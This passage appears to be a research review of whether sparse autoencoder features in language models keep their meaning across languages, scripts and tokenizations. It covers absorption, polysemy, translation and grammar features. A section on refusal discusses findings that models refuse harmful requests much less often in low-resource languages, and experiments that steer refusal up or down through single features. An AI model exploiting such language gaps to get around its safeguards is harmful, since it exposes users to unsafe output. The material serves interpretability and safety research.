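Absorption happens because training penalizes each active feature. Suppose each one adds λ to the loss. Representing the word "short" with both a "short" feature and a "starts with S" feature then adds 2λ. If the "short" feature also encodes "starts with S", the SAE gets the same reconstruction and adds only λ. In a simulation with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. Chanin and colleagues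 found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of public ones.

The same could happen with *aerodrom*, the Serbian word for airport. The concept "airport" is present whenever a feature for that word fires, so training could build the concept into the word's feature and leave the general "airport" feature silent on Serbian sentences. Someone testing the English label would record a miss, although the SAE would still represent the concept.

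Nobody appears to have shown that splitting or absorption happens across languages. Chanin and colleagues tested only tokens made of English letters, and Karne left open which features fire when an expected one doesn't. Two parts of Karne's study loosely fit the idea. Overlap was lower in SAEs with 16 times as many features, where splitting should be more common, but it fell for every comparison, not just those between languages. Karne's label test also used very sparse SAEs, with about 10 to 20 active features per token. Chanin and colleagues found that features in such SAEs tend to fire rarely on the wrong words but miss many of the right ones. Karne varied sparsity only in the overlap comparisons, so the effect of sparsity on the label test's miss rates is unknown.

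Absorption explains the difference between the two Serbian scripts less well. An SAE with 16,384 features is unlikely to learn a feature for a rare word, and Cyrillic Serbian is probably rarer in its training text than Latin Serbian. Absorption by features for single words should therefore be more common in Latin script, but Karne found more misses in Cyrillic.

To test for absorption directly, a researcher could take a sentence where the "airport" feature fails to fire on the Serbian version, find features that fire only on that version, and check whether their directions contain part of the "airport" direction. If they do, switching one of them off should affect what the model writes about airports.

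There might also be no feature that captures the content. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, researchers recorded Gemma-3-4B's activity at an intermediate layer during a good translation into English and inserted it during a bad translation into another language. This switched the output to English. A single direction, averaged over many examples, had the same effect, but no set of SAE features reproduced it. Although that signal concerned the output language and not a topic such as airports, it is an example of activity that clearly affects the output but that the SAE's features hardly capture.

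### Script

The Cyrillic and Latin versions of a Serbian sentence have the same words in the same order, so a feature that fires on only one of them must depend on the letters or on the tokens made from them. It is still unclear whether the model generally learns separate features for each script.

Verma and colleagues argue that models represent a language's scripts separately. At every layer of Llama-3.2-1B's SAEs, they found little overlap between the features specific to a language in its native script and those in Latin letters. Changing the word order had much less effect. In Llama-3-8B, the units tied to a language had an overlap of about 0.25 between the two scripts, but about 0.60 between normal and shuffled text.

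The study provides strong evidence that features marking a language depend on its script, but almost none about features for topics, such as one labeled "airport". To count as tied to a language, an SAE feature had to be active in at least 98% of the texts in some language and on at least 10% of the tokens. Few features for particular topics could meet that standard.

A model might also treat converted text differently simply because it can't read it. To check this, Verma and colleagues had models translate both versions into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures how close a translation is to a reference. The scores for Gemma-2-9B differ widely between languages:

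| Language | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The paper concludes that too little training on such text did not cause the separation. That is reasonable for Russian, which the model translates almost as well in Latin letters as in Cyrillic, but not for Japanese or Chinese. The model loses most of its ability to translate those languages when they are written in Latin letters, so unfamiliarity could easily explain the different features.

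### Tokenization

Changing the script also changes the tokens. Gemma's tokenizer uses 1.24 tokens per word for Karne's English sentences, 1.98 for Serbian in Latin script and 2.26 for Serbian in Cyrillic. When a word is split into more tokens, the model has to combine them before it can respond to the word's meaning, which might weaken the features for that meaning.

In Karne's check, differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two Serbian scripts, so the number of tokens seems to matter little there. That doesn't rule out tokenization, because two versions with the same number of tokens still consist of different tokens. Every pair has that difference, so a correlation across pairs can't detect its effect. Verma and colleagues respond to the tokenization objection by pointing out that the scripts remain separate in intermediate layers, well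 after the tokens enter the model. But a difference that starts with the tokens could persist into those layers, so this doesn't rule out tokenization either.

The trend with depth is a better argument against a simple tokenization effect. If the gap between the scripts came from difficulty assembling Cyrillic words from their pieces, it should be largest in the early layers and shrink as the model combined the pieces. Karne found almost no gap at layer 16 and the largest one at layer 53. However, Karne measured overlap, not how often labeled features miss, so nobody has tested whether a feature misses more often on sentences that the tokenizer splits more finely.

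### Scarcity in training text

Karne favors the explanation that features work best on the kinds of text the model has seen most. Karne takes each language's share of web pages from Common Crawl. For the two Serbian scripts, Karne uses a 2016 estimate from Serbia's internet domain registry that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic. The next table applies that split to Serbian's share of web pages. Its last column averages Karne's miss rates over the four layers.

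| Text | Estimated share of web pages | Tokens per word | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40–45% | 1.24 | 10.1% |
| Russian | 6–7% | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| Serbian, Latin | 0.14–0.19% | 1.98 | 22.2% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 0.06–0.08% | 2.26 | 26.1% |

The miss rate rises as the share falls, as the explanation predicts. But this is a correlation across four kinds of text that also differ in other ways. For example, ranking them by the number of tokens per word gives the same order. That number may itself be a result of scarcity, since a tokenizer usually has more whole-word tokens for languages that were common in the text used to build it.

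Because Karne's selection favors English and Russian, the fairest comparison is between the two Serbian scripts, which leaves only two data points. The miss rate also falls unevenly as the number of web pages grows. Russian has roughly 40 times as many pages as Serbian in Latin script, and its miss rate is 7 percentage points lower. Latin Serbian has a little over twice as many pages as Cyrillic Serbian, yet its miss rate is 4 percentage points lower. Either the share of web pages is a poor guide to what Gemma was trained on, or something besides scarcity adds to the gap between the scripts.

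Scarce Serbian text could also have weakened the link the model learned between Serbian words and their meanings, or left the SAE with too little Serbian to learn features and thresholds that suit it. Larger Gemma models have lower Serbian miss rates, as we would expect if bigger models learn more from the same scarce text, but each model has its own SAEs, so differences between the SAEs could also explain the result. Karne also suggests that deeper layers may increasingly favor the forms of text that the model has seen most, which would explain why the gap grows with depth, but has no direct evidence for this.

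Serbian would allow a cleaner experiment, because a program can convert Serbian text between Latin and Cyrillic without changing a word. Researchers could train several small models on the same text with the same tokenizer, varying only how much of the Serbian is in Cyrillic. If the miss rate on Cyrillic fell as the Cyrillic share rose, the amount of Cyrillic training text would be the cause. They could then keep one model fixed and vary the script only in the SAE's training text, to measure how much of the effect comes from the SAE.

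## When a feature fires but indicates something else

When a feature fires on a Serbian sentence, the user applies its English label to that sentence, so it can mislead them more than a feature that doesn't fire. The label can be wrong in several ways, which the table illustrates with an invented feature that responds to airports in English.

| How the meaning differs | What the "airport" feature does in Serbian |
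|---|---|
| It covers less | Fires on passenger airports but not on airfields |
| It covers more | Also fires on railway stations and harbors |
| It follows a word form | Fires on the English word "Airport" in a hotel's name but not on *aerodrom* |
| It marks a language | Fires on nearly all Serbian text |
| It relates differently to behavior | Fires on the same sentences, but they no longer lead the model to give travel advice |

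To show that a feature's meaning has shifted between languages, a researcher has to find that its label fits in one language but not the other. Few published examples meet that standard, and some of the best-known ones have other explanations.

### Narrower and broader meanings

Two of Karne's examples might show a feature covering less in Cyrillic. The "political leaders" feature at layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about Hu encouraging developing countries to avoid an old path. The "Olympic athletes" feature at layer 40 did not fire on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about Maciej Krezel, a visually impaired Polish skier. Each feature fired on the other three versions of its sentence. The second case is less clear because a visually impaired skier would normally compete in the Paralympics, so the "Olympic athletes" label may already be imprecise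 in English.

It would take a pattern of misses, not just one, to show that a feature has a narrower meaning. For example, the feature might fire on Cyrillic sentences about presidents but never on ones about ministers. Karne's data has only a few sentences per feature, so it can't reveal such patterns.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* includes a feature that may be broader than its label. Feature 97688 at layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B is labeled as responding to verb endings in Romance languages, and its strongest examples are mostly Italian. But it also fires in nearly all the Turkish texts, often on verb endings such as the one in *bulmuşlar* ("they found"). Turkish is unrelated to Italian, so the feature may respond to verb endings more generally. It may instead just mark Turkish, since almost every Turkish sentence contains a verb and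 both explanations therefore predict the same firing.

Nobody appears to have shown a topic feature becoming broader in translation. In Karne's data, features fired on unrelated Serbian sentences about as rarely as on unrelated English ones, which is evidence against a general broadening. But that test would not detect an "airport" feature that had widened to include railway stations, because the control sentences had nothing to do with travel.

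### Language features labeled as topics

The same study of Llama 3.2 1B has much better evidence of features that indicate a language but are labeled as being about a topic. The researchers selected features that fire in at least 98% of the texts in one language and much less often in any other. GPT-4.1 then labeled each feature from its 40 strongest examples, drawn from 15 languages. The researchers scored each label with Paulo and colleagues' detection test, using 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't.

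| Language the feature marks | Layer | Topic in the label | Active texts the label identified, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 5 | Thailand | 4 |
| Portuguese | 7 | Brazil | 7 |
| Vietnamese | 9 | Places in Cambodia | 1 |
| Hindi | 10 | Pakistan and the year 1947 | 2 |
| Korean | 10 | King Sejong and the Korean alphabet | 2 |
| Korean | 12 | King Sejong and the Korean alphabet | 3 |

The "Thailand" feature fired in 1,997 Thai texts, including one about bathing in a stream. One of the "King Sejong" features fired on a Korean sentence about the result of a match between two men with Japanese names. The labels were rarely wrong about the texts they picked out, because those texts resembled the strongest examples, but they missed nearly all the other texts in which the features fired.

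These labels were wrong because the strongest activations came from a different kind of text than most of the other activations. The "Thailand" feature activates most strongly on words such as the Italian *thailandesi* and the Portuguese *tailandesa*, and more weakly on ordinary Thai text. An explainer given only the strongest examples, which refer to Thailand in several languages, produces the label "Thailand".

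The researchers present these features as evidence that SAEs capture knowledge relevant to each language. That may be true of the strong activations, but judging by the scores, it describes only a small part of what the features do. The "Thailand" feature is also fairly convincing evidence that a feature's meaning can depend on the language. Its label is probably a good guide in Italian or English, where it seldom fires, but in Thai its firing reveals almost nothing about the topic. Using examples from several languages didn't prevent this labeling error and may have helped cause it, since most of the strongest examples came from other languages.

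A less certain case is a Thai feature at layer 12 whose label describes polite, formal and explanatory constructions in Japanese and Korean. The label identified 13 of the 50 active texts. The feature probably responds to something much more common than politeness, because it fired in 1,996 Thai texts, including a casual remark by someone who decided to do something and did it. But Thai has polite forms of its own, so the feature could represent politeness in all three languages. The label of the Tiny Aya team's "Japanese politeness" feature is similarly doubtful, because that feature was strongest on a Tamil token.

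### Features that follow a word

Some features respond to a particular word, whatever it means in context. Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of an English–Japanese model at six points in its training. Partway through, one feature fired on "known" in phrases such as "also known as", and another fired on 設備, a Japanese word for equipment. In the finished model, one feature fired where a text in either language defined a term. At each point, the researchers sorted 100 features by hand. Features for single words became more common until the middle of training, and features for concepts became more common after that.

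In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how often SAE features fail to separate the senses of an English word. They took 407 nouns and verbs with two unrelated senses, such as "bank", from a collection of sentences in which people had marked each word's sense. They ran the sentences through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and recorded the features at the last token of the word.

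A feature counted as active for a word if it fired in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. It counted as sense-blind if it fired for both senses and its average activations, μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub>, were close together relative to their spread:

$$d = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma_{pooled}} < 0.5$$

Suppose a feature averages 4.0 on sentences about financial banks and 3.6 on sentences about riverbanks, with a standard deviation of 1. Then *d* is 0.4, and the feature is sense-blind. These are the results for five of GPT-2's layers with two sizes of SAE:

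| Layer | Sense-blind share, about 32,000 features | Sense-blind share, about 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

In the smaller SAE, 18 to 32% of the active features didn't separate the senses, and a dictionary four times as large did no better. In Pythia-410M, another small model, the share was 19 to 36%. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) had already found that a better trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction doesn't necessarily make features better at separating concepts. It also found that deeper layers help distinguish a word's senses, which fits the decline from layer 0 to layer 8 but not the rise at layer 11.

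Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132 at layer 8. Its Neuronpedia label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but the feature fires on 47.5% of their inputs. It is sense-blind for 232 of the words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell". The label is inadequate, since intensifying words couldn't account for nearly half of the inputs.

The paper concludes that this feature encodes word form, but a feature that responds in much the same way to "church" and "kick" isn't identifying either word. It may respond to something common to many sentences, such as a grammatical role. The same problem affects the overall percentages, because any feature unrelated to a word's sense can count as sense-blind. The researchers separately identified neurons that respond consistently to one word and not to others, but the SAE percentages don't include that step.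 So 18 to 32% is better read as an upper limit on the share of features tied to a particular word. The range also applies only to features active on words with several meanings, in a small model tested in English.

The paper has broader evidence on neurons, from nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. Neuron activity was more similar when two sentences used the same word with different meanings than when they used different words with the same meaning. In Llama-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. Translation is like the same-meaning condition, because it keeps the meaning and replaces the word.

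A feature tied to an English word can't be expected to fire on the word's translations. Serbian uses *banka* for a financial bank and *obala* for a riverbank. A feature that responds to the written word "bank" shouldn't fire on *obala*. It might fire on *banka*, which contains the same four letters, but not on the Cyrillic банка, which becomes different tokens. If most of the feature's strongest English examples were about finance, its label might be "banks and lending". A tester would then conclude that the feature stops representing the concept in Cyrillic, although it never represented the concept in English either.

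A tester can check whether a feature is bound to a word rather than its meaning using English alone. A feature for finance should still fire when "lender" replaces "bank", but not when "bank" means the side of a river. Sets of features overlap substantially between languages in larger multilingual models, so word-bound features can't explain all the misses there.

### False friends, gender and culture

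False friends, words that look alike but differ in meaning across languages, could make a feature fire where its label doesn't apply. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) gives the example of *polisi*, which means "police" in Indonesian and "policy" in Malay. A feature tied to that spelling and labeled "police" from Indonesian examples would fire on Malay sentences about policy.

Nobody appears to have documented an SAE feature that fires in another language but indicates something else there, but material for testing this exists. *Thank You, Stingray* uses false friends to test how well multilingual models understand words, but does not examine features. For Dutch and English, *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like* (2026) lists 2,806 words that share both form and meaning and 511 false friends. It sets aside words that are both, such as *monster*, which in Dutch can mean either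 "monster" or "sample". A researcher could run sentences containing the listed words through a model and check whether its features respond to spelling or meaning.

Grammatical gender is another plausible cause. The Spanish word for table, *mesa*, is feminine, so a feature labeled "women" from English text might respond to feminine grammar in a Spanish sentence about furniture. There seems to be no documented case of this either, nor of a feature for a culture-bound concept that changes its meaning in translation. The "King Sejong" features come closest to such a change in meaning, but they mostly mark Korean text.

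### A refusal feature that appears to reverse

An online forum post reports a larger change in Gemma-2-2B-IT, the version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions. Feature 14018 is associated with refusing requests in English but with not refusing them in Japanese. The post concludes that features that signal refusal in English don't keep that meaning in other languages.

The experiment used 200 entries from a safety benchmark, which GPT-4o-mini translated into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. The researcher recorded the SAE's features on each request and let the model write 30 tokens in response. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the response was a refusal. For each feature, a logistic model estimated how the probability of refusal, *p*, varies with the feature's standardized activation *z*:

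$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z$$

For feature 14018, β₁ was +0.979 in English (p = 0.014) and −0.787 in Japanese, so when the activation rose by one standard deviation, the odds of refusal became about 2.7 times as high in English but fell by more than half in Japanese.

The problem is that the researcher found the feature by testing the SAE's 16,384 features one by one, skipping those with unusable data, such as a constant activation. If the researcher had tested all of them and none had any connection with refusal, about 819 would still have passed the 0.05 threshold in English by chance. In another language, their associations would scatter around zero, and about half would change sign. Chance alone would therefore produce the post's general finding that English refusal features weaken in other languages and often reverse.

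Two other details fit this explanation. The post reports that features chosen in Japanese, Spanish or Dutch also weaken in other languages. Chance would produce this too, because the language used for selection always has an advantage. The post's graph also shows only features that passed the test in English, together with the non-English results that failed it. It leaves out the features that held up, so it can't show how common they are.

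Chance is a less certain explanation for feature 14018 itself. The post gives a Japanese p-value of 0.999 for a test of whether the feature goes with *more* refusal. The p-value for the opposite direction is about 0.001, which is stronger evidence than the English result. Among 819 features selected by chance, we would expect about one reversal that strong. However, the post mentions only "dozens" of features that correlated with refusal in English. If there were 50, we would expect 0.05 such reversals in Japanese, so chance would be a poor explanation. Whether chance explains the reversal depends on how many features the researcher tested, which the post doesn't give.

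A simple check would be to choose the features using half of the English requests, then test them on the other half and on the Japanese translations. If they weakened as much on the unused English requests as on the translations, language would not be the cause.

The measurements have problems as well. No person checked the translations, and a single model judged every response. The post also places feature 14018 in the final layer in one passage and in layer 12 in another, so another researcher can't be sure which feature to examine.

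A commenter on the post suspected that the judgments of refusal had changed rather than the feature. Many Japanese refusals may start with a polite preamble, and a 30-token limit might cut them off before the refusal itself. Suppose the feature is active on requests that the model is about to decline apologetically. The English reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" fits within 30 tokens, so the judge records a refusal, but a Japanese reply might be cut off during the apology and count as no refusal. The feature would then appear to reverse even though it meant the same thing in both languages.

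To test this, the commenter suggested computing a refusal direction from a few tokens that mark a refusal in each language. The researcher would then check whether feature 14018 makes refusal tokens more likely in English and less likely in Japanese in the same contexts. This would avoid the judge and the length limit. The commenter said a reversal under those conditions would be much more convincing.

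*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes the objection more plausible, though it studies a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, on factual questions the model could not answer. Kazei used an SAE to break the model's refusal direction into features for a standard opening phrase, apology, official language and hedging. So an apparently single refusal signal can consist largely of ways of speaking, which differ between languages. Kazei didn't compare languages, and declining for lack of knowledge may work differently from declining a harmful request.

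Kazei's results also point to a weakness in the commenter's test. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B along the refusal direction made it start most answers with a refusal phrase, but only about a third of those answers turned into refusals. Someone who measures only refusal tokens could mistake an effect on phrasing for an effect on refusing. It would be safer to also let the model finish its answers and have speakers of each language judge them.

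### The same meaning with a different link to behavior

Even a confirmed reversal wouldn't prove that the feature's meaning had changed. Suppose a feature represents violence equally well in English and Japanese, but compared with other requests, the model refuses violent ones more often in English and less often in Japanese. The feature would correlate positively with refusal in English and negatively in Japanese, even though "violence" would be the right label in both.

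*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found something similar across 23 languages, though without a reversal. Models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text but only 43.9% in those with little. A simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal activity, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one) over 0.85 in most languages. The models' activity still contained information about whether a request was harmful, but that information led to refusal less often. The classifier used the activity as a whole, so this doesn't show that any single SAE feature kept its meaning.

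Faruna changed a single feature instead of only observing it. In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Faruna chose a feature of Llama-3-8B that was much more active on harmful English requests than on harmless ones, then raised the model's activity along its direction. The effect on refusals of harmful requests varied widely:

| Language | Refused before | Refused after |
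|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 30% | 100% |
| Igala | 16% | 78% |
| Hausa | 22% | 75% |
| Swahili | 46% | 66% |
| Yoruba | 14% | 20% |
| Arabic | 90% | 42% |

The fall in Arabic is the closest match to the forum post's reversal, and because Faruna changed the activity directly, it can't be a chance correlation. But the effect sizes are unreliable. Faruna used different strengths in different languages, and the weakest setting lowered Arabic refusals by only five points. Arabic refusals were also already at 90%, so they had little room to rise. One person checked a sample of the outputs and found that many apparent refusals from models of this size only expressed uncertainty about the language. For a second method on the same model, adding the reported gains to the baselines would put refusals above 100% in four of the six languages, so some baselines may be wrong.

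A feature's label may not reveal its link to refusal, even in English. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) identified features that affect refusal and looked up their automatic labels. One label was "phrases related to safety and expertise in produce use", so a search of the labels for "refusal" would have missed that feature.

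## Whether a shared feature has the same effect in every language

A feature labeled "airport" could fire on the right sentences in both English and Serbian but have different effects. In English it might lead the model to write about flights, while in Serbian the later layers might not use it. The feature's encoder row determines when it fires, but its effect depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers respond to that direction. Those layers also receive everything else the model has computed about the text, including its language.

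*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) suggests an order of questions for studying multilingual features. The first is what varies between the texts, and the last is whether a matched feature has the predicted effect across languages.

### Removing, adding and swapping

To test an effect, researchers change the feature's value while the model runs. If the feature has activation *a* and direction **d**, they replace the model's activity **x** with

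$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - a)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Setting *v* to zero removes the feature, and setting it above *a* strengthens it. Setting *v* to the feature's value on another text, such as a translation, swaps the two values. The rest of **x** stays the same, including the part the SAE can't reconstruct. Some studies instead add or subtract a fixed amount of **d**, whether or not the feature is active.

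Removing a feature and adding its direction can give different results. If the feature is inactive on a Serbian sentence, its activation *a* is already zero, so removing it changes nothing, but adding its direction may still change the output. Removal shows whether the model was relying on the feature, while addition shows how the model responds when the feature is on.

The effect also has to be specific to the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports that suppressing the features shared by all 15 of its languages in Llama 3.2 1B made the model's predictions worse by similar amounts in every language. This shows that the features matter in all of those languages, but not that their effects are specific to a concept, because suppressing a feature for full stops could produce the same result. A test also needs random features or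 directions for comparison, because a large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction alters what it writes.

### Translation features with opposite effects

Of the 22 recurring features that Nguyen and colleagues found in each of two Gemma models, only one had a consistent effect on translation. The researchers doubled each feature or set it to zero at the end of the prompt, then scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. These are the changes in score for three of the Gemma 2 2B features, with the instruction in the source language:

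| Feature | Change | English to Chinese | Chinese to English | Chinese to Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, 5717 | Doubled | +4.6 | +2.3 | +5.2 |
| | Removed | −5.9 | −0.5 | −4.0 |
| Layer 24, 8119 | Doubled | +1.8 | −1.1 | +1.0 |
| | Removed | −3.1 | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| Layer 25, 14186 | Doubled | +1.7 | −5.7 | −3.6 |
| | Removed | −9.1 | +1.6 | −5.7 |

Feature 5717 helps in all three columns. Removing either of the other two features harms translation into Chinese and Japanese but slightly improves translation into English. Both features are in the last two layers, so they may help the model write in languages other than English, though nobody has tested that. A label based only on when they fire wouldn't show that their effect reverses for English.

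Feature 5717 seems to make the model start translating. When the model was asked to translate English into Chinese, 35.6% of its outputs weren't translations. Doubling the feature reduced that share to 21.9%, and removing the feature raised it to 52.9%. Doubling it improved translation scores in all 23 tested combinations of source, target and instruction language, but had little effect on summarizing or on finding names in a text.

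The count of one feature in 22 is less certain for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2. In Gemma 3, six other features also helped when doubled and hurt when removed in all four language combinations the researchers had used to find them. Their effects were mostly smaller, so whether they count as shared depends on how large an effect one requires.

### Grammar

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that languages share for number, gender, tense and other grammatical categories. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using mostly English text.

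To find the relevant features, they used sentences in 23 languages in which linguists had marked each word's grammar. They trained a separate classifier for each category in each language, such as gender in French, to detect the category from the model's activity. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a classifier's score *m* by multiplying the slope of the score by the difference in the feature's activation between two contrasting inputs:

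$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{2} - a_{1})$$

In practice they combined the slopes at ten points between the two activations, which is more accurate than using one.

The 32 most influential features for each classifier were compared across languages. For some categories, the overlap between two languages reached about 21 features, or 50% of the distinct features in their combined lists. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was similar in the two models for most categories, so a model doesn't seem to need training text balanced across languages to develop shared grammatical features.

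The researchers then removed every feature that appeared on at least two languages' lists. The average performance of Llama's classifiers fell to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for nearly all of the drop.

Some damage to the classifiers' performance was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen features that the classifiers relied on. The proportion of the damage that came from the most widely shared features is more informative. But the results are averages, which could hide languages where the shared features matter less. Classifier performance also doesn't directly measure the model's own behavior, and Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a strong effect on a classifier had no similar effect on what the model wrote.

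Their translation experiment tested the model's writing directly. For each of tense, gender and number, they picked one shared feature whose examples were easy to interpret. They set that feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation while the model translated among English, French, German and Turkish. Strengthening a past-tense feature, for example, should make the model translate a present-tense sentence into the past tense. They tried 64 examples in each setting and checked the results with the classifiers.

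One feature was often enough to change the intended category, and it rarely changed the others, but for some categories it often failed. The researchers also had to adjust how strongly they applied the feature for each concept and language, and some outputs turned into nonsense. These results are good evidence that the same direction can have the same kind of effect in several languages, but weaker evidence that the effect is equally strong in each, because adjusting the strength for each language would hide a difference.

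A feature's label could also be incomplete in every language. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% across all pairs of categories. A feature labeled "masculine" from its examples might partly represent singular number.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found grammar shared across languages without using SAEs. They studied four models, including Llama-3.2-3B and a version of Tiny Aya. In one language, they trained a single direction to control a grammatical choice, such as "is" or "are" after "The man near the cabinet", and then swapped values along that direction in other languages.

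The effect carried over between languages for all three constructions tested and was consistently larger than in the controls, so shared grammar isn't just a product of how SAEs divide up a model's activity. Because the effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar, a direction found in English may work better in Dutch than in Japanese.

### Informal language

Slang is a harder case than grammar because it differs so much between cultures. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) studied it in Gemma-2-9B-IT using words that have both a literal and a slang sense, such as English "sick" (ill or impressive) and Russian *пушка* (a gun or something excellent). A feature that responds only to the word itself can't distinguish the two senses.

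They collected 8,621 examples in English, Hebrew and Russian and scored each of the SAE's 131,072 features by how much more often it fired on slang uses than on literal ones:

$$\Delta_i = P(a_i > 0 \mid \text{slang}) - P(a_i > 0 \mid \text{literal})$$

Nine features were on the top-100 lists for all three languages at layer 9, and ten were at layer 20. In 10,000 shuffles of the slang and literal labels, an average of 0.74 features were on all three lists, and never more than seven. This overlap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. At layer 20, 210 of the 250 different features were on only one list.

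Even the shared features don't fire equally often in each language. The table gives the share of slang and literal tokens that activated the two highest-scoring ones at layer 20:

| Feature | English slang / literal | Hebrew slang / literal | Russian slang / literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% / 7.8% | 24.0% / 2.8% | 28.8% / 1.3% |
| 93521 | 40.7% / 1.0% | 13.4% / 0.3% | 43.0% / 1.0% |

Both features rarely fire on literal uses, but feature 35440 fires on 60% of the English slang tokens and only 24% of the Hebrew ones. Some of this difference may come from the choice of words, because five terms make up 78.5% of the Hebrew slang examples.

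To test the effect, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten shared features at layer 20 and scaled the result to length one. They multiplied it by a strength from −150 to 100 and added it to the model's activity while the model completed 20 sentence openings in each of nine languages. GPT-4o-mini rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). A negative correlation between strength and rating means the text became less formal as the strength increased.

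| Language | Used to choose the features? | Correlation of strength with formality |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.506 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.398 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.505 |
| German | No | −0.458 |
| Japanese | No | −0.508 |
| Hindi | No | −0.425 |
| Thai | No | −0.499 |
| Georgian | No | −0.328 |
| Amharic | No | −0.437 |

In the six languages not used to choose the features, average formality fell from 0.548 at the lowest strength to 0.245 at the highest. A correlation of −0.5 means strength accounts for about a quarter of the variation in formality. In Georgian, it accounts for about a ninth.

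As the strength rose from −150 to 150, the shared features lowered formality in English from 0.615 to 0.165, while sets of ten random features left it at about 0.43. The result was similar in German, the only other language in this comparison.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings are less trustworthy in some languages. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.77 in English and 0.80 in German, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Nobody checked the other five languages. About a tenth of the completions also switched language, mostly to English, so a slangy English reply to an Amharic prompt could count as a success. These completions are probably too few to explain the whole effect.

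The experiment doesn't show that each of the ten features works in every language, because the researchers added them together. Features that were on the lists for two languages but not the third still made the model's writing in the third language less formal. So a feature doesn't have to be one of the best detectors of slang in a language to affect how the model writes in it.

### Negation

*"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation* (October 2026) provides the strongest results for single features. The researchers used only English to select a negation feature in each of three models. They ranked features by how much more strongly they activated on negated sentences than on matching affirmative ones, then tried the top ten in each promising layer. Only a small fraction of the 20 to 50 candidates per model had much control over negation, so even within English, a feature's activation was a poor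 guide to its effect.

While the model translated a sentence, the researchers added the chosen feature's direction to every token of the source sentence to introduce a negation, or subtracted it to remove one. A success had to reverse the meaning, stay in the right language, avoid garbled text and preserve the rest of the content. The table shows the success rates for adding and removing negation, with about 100 sentences for each:

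| Source language | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0% / 91.0% | 97.0% / 95.0% | 83.8% / 91.0% |
| Vietnamese | 91.0% / 95.9% | 93.0% / 93.9% | 72.0% / 57.1% |
| French | 97.0% / 95.0% | 99.0% / 97.0% | 87.0% / 92.0% |
| Chinese | 95.0% / 94.8% | 96.0% / 97.8% | 90.0% / 82.3% |
| Russian | 96.0% / 99.0% | 96.0% / 95.0% | 91.5% / 94.9% |
| Hindi | 95.0% / 86.9% | 97.0% / 92.0% | 86.6% / 94.3% |
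| Arabic | 97.0% / 95.0% | 99.0% / 96.0% | 92.8% / 92.2% |
| Indonesian | 92.9% / 97.0% | 93.0% / 99.0% | 77.2% / 91.9% |

A typical random direction of the same size as the researchers' best non-SAE direction never added a negation and removed one in at most 8% of cases. The features also worked on longer sentences adapted from FLORES. Gemma's and Qwen's features succeeded at least 91% of the time. Llama's removed negations about as reliably, but added them to only 68% of French and 63% of Chinese sentences.

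In every row except English, the model was translating into English. The experiment with short sentences therefore shows that the feature controls how the model processes negation in a Hindi source sentence, but it does not test whether the feature makes the model write a negation in Hindi.

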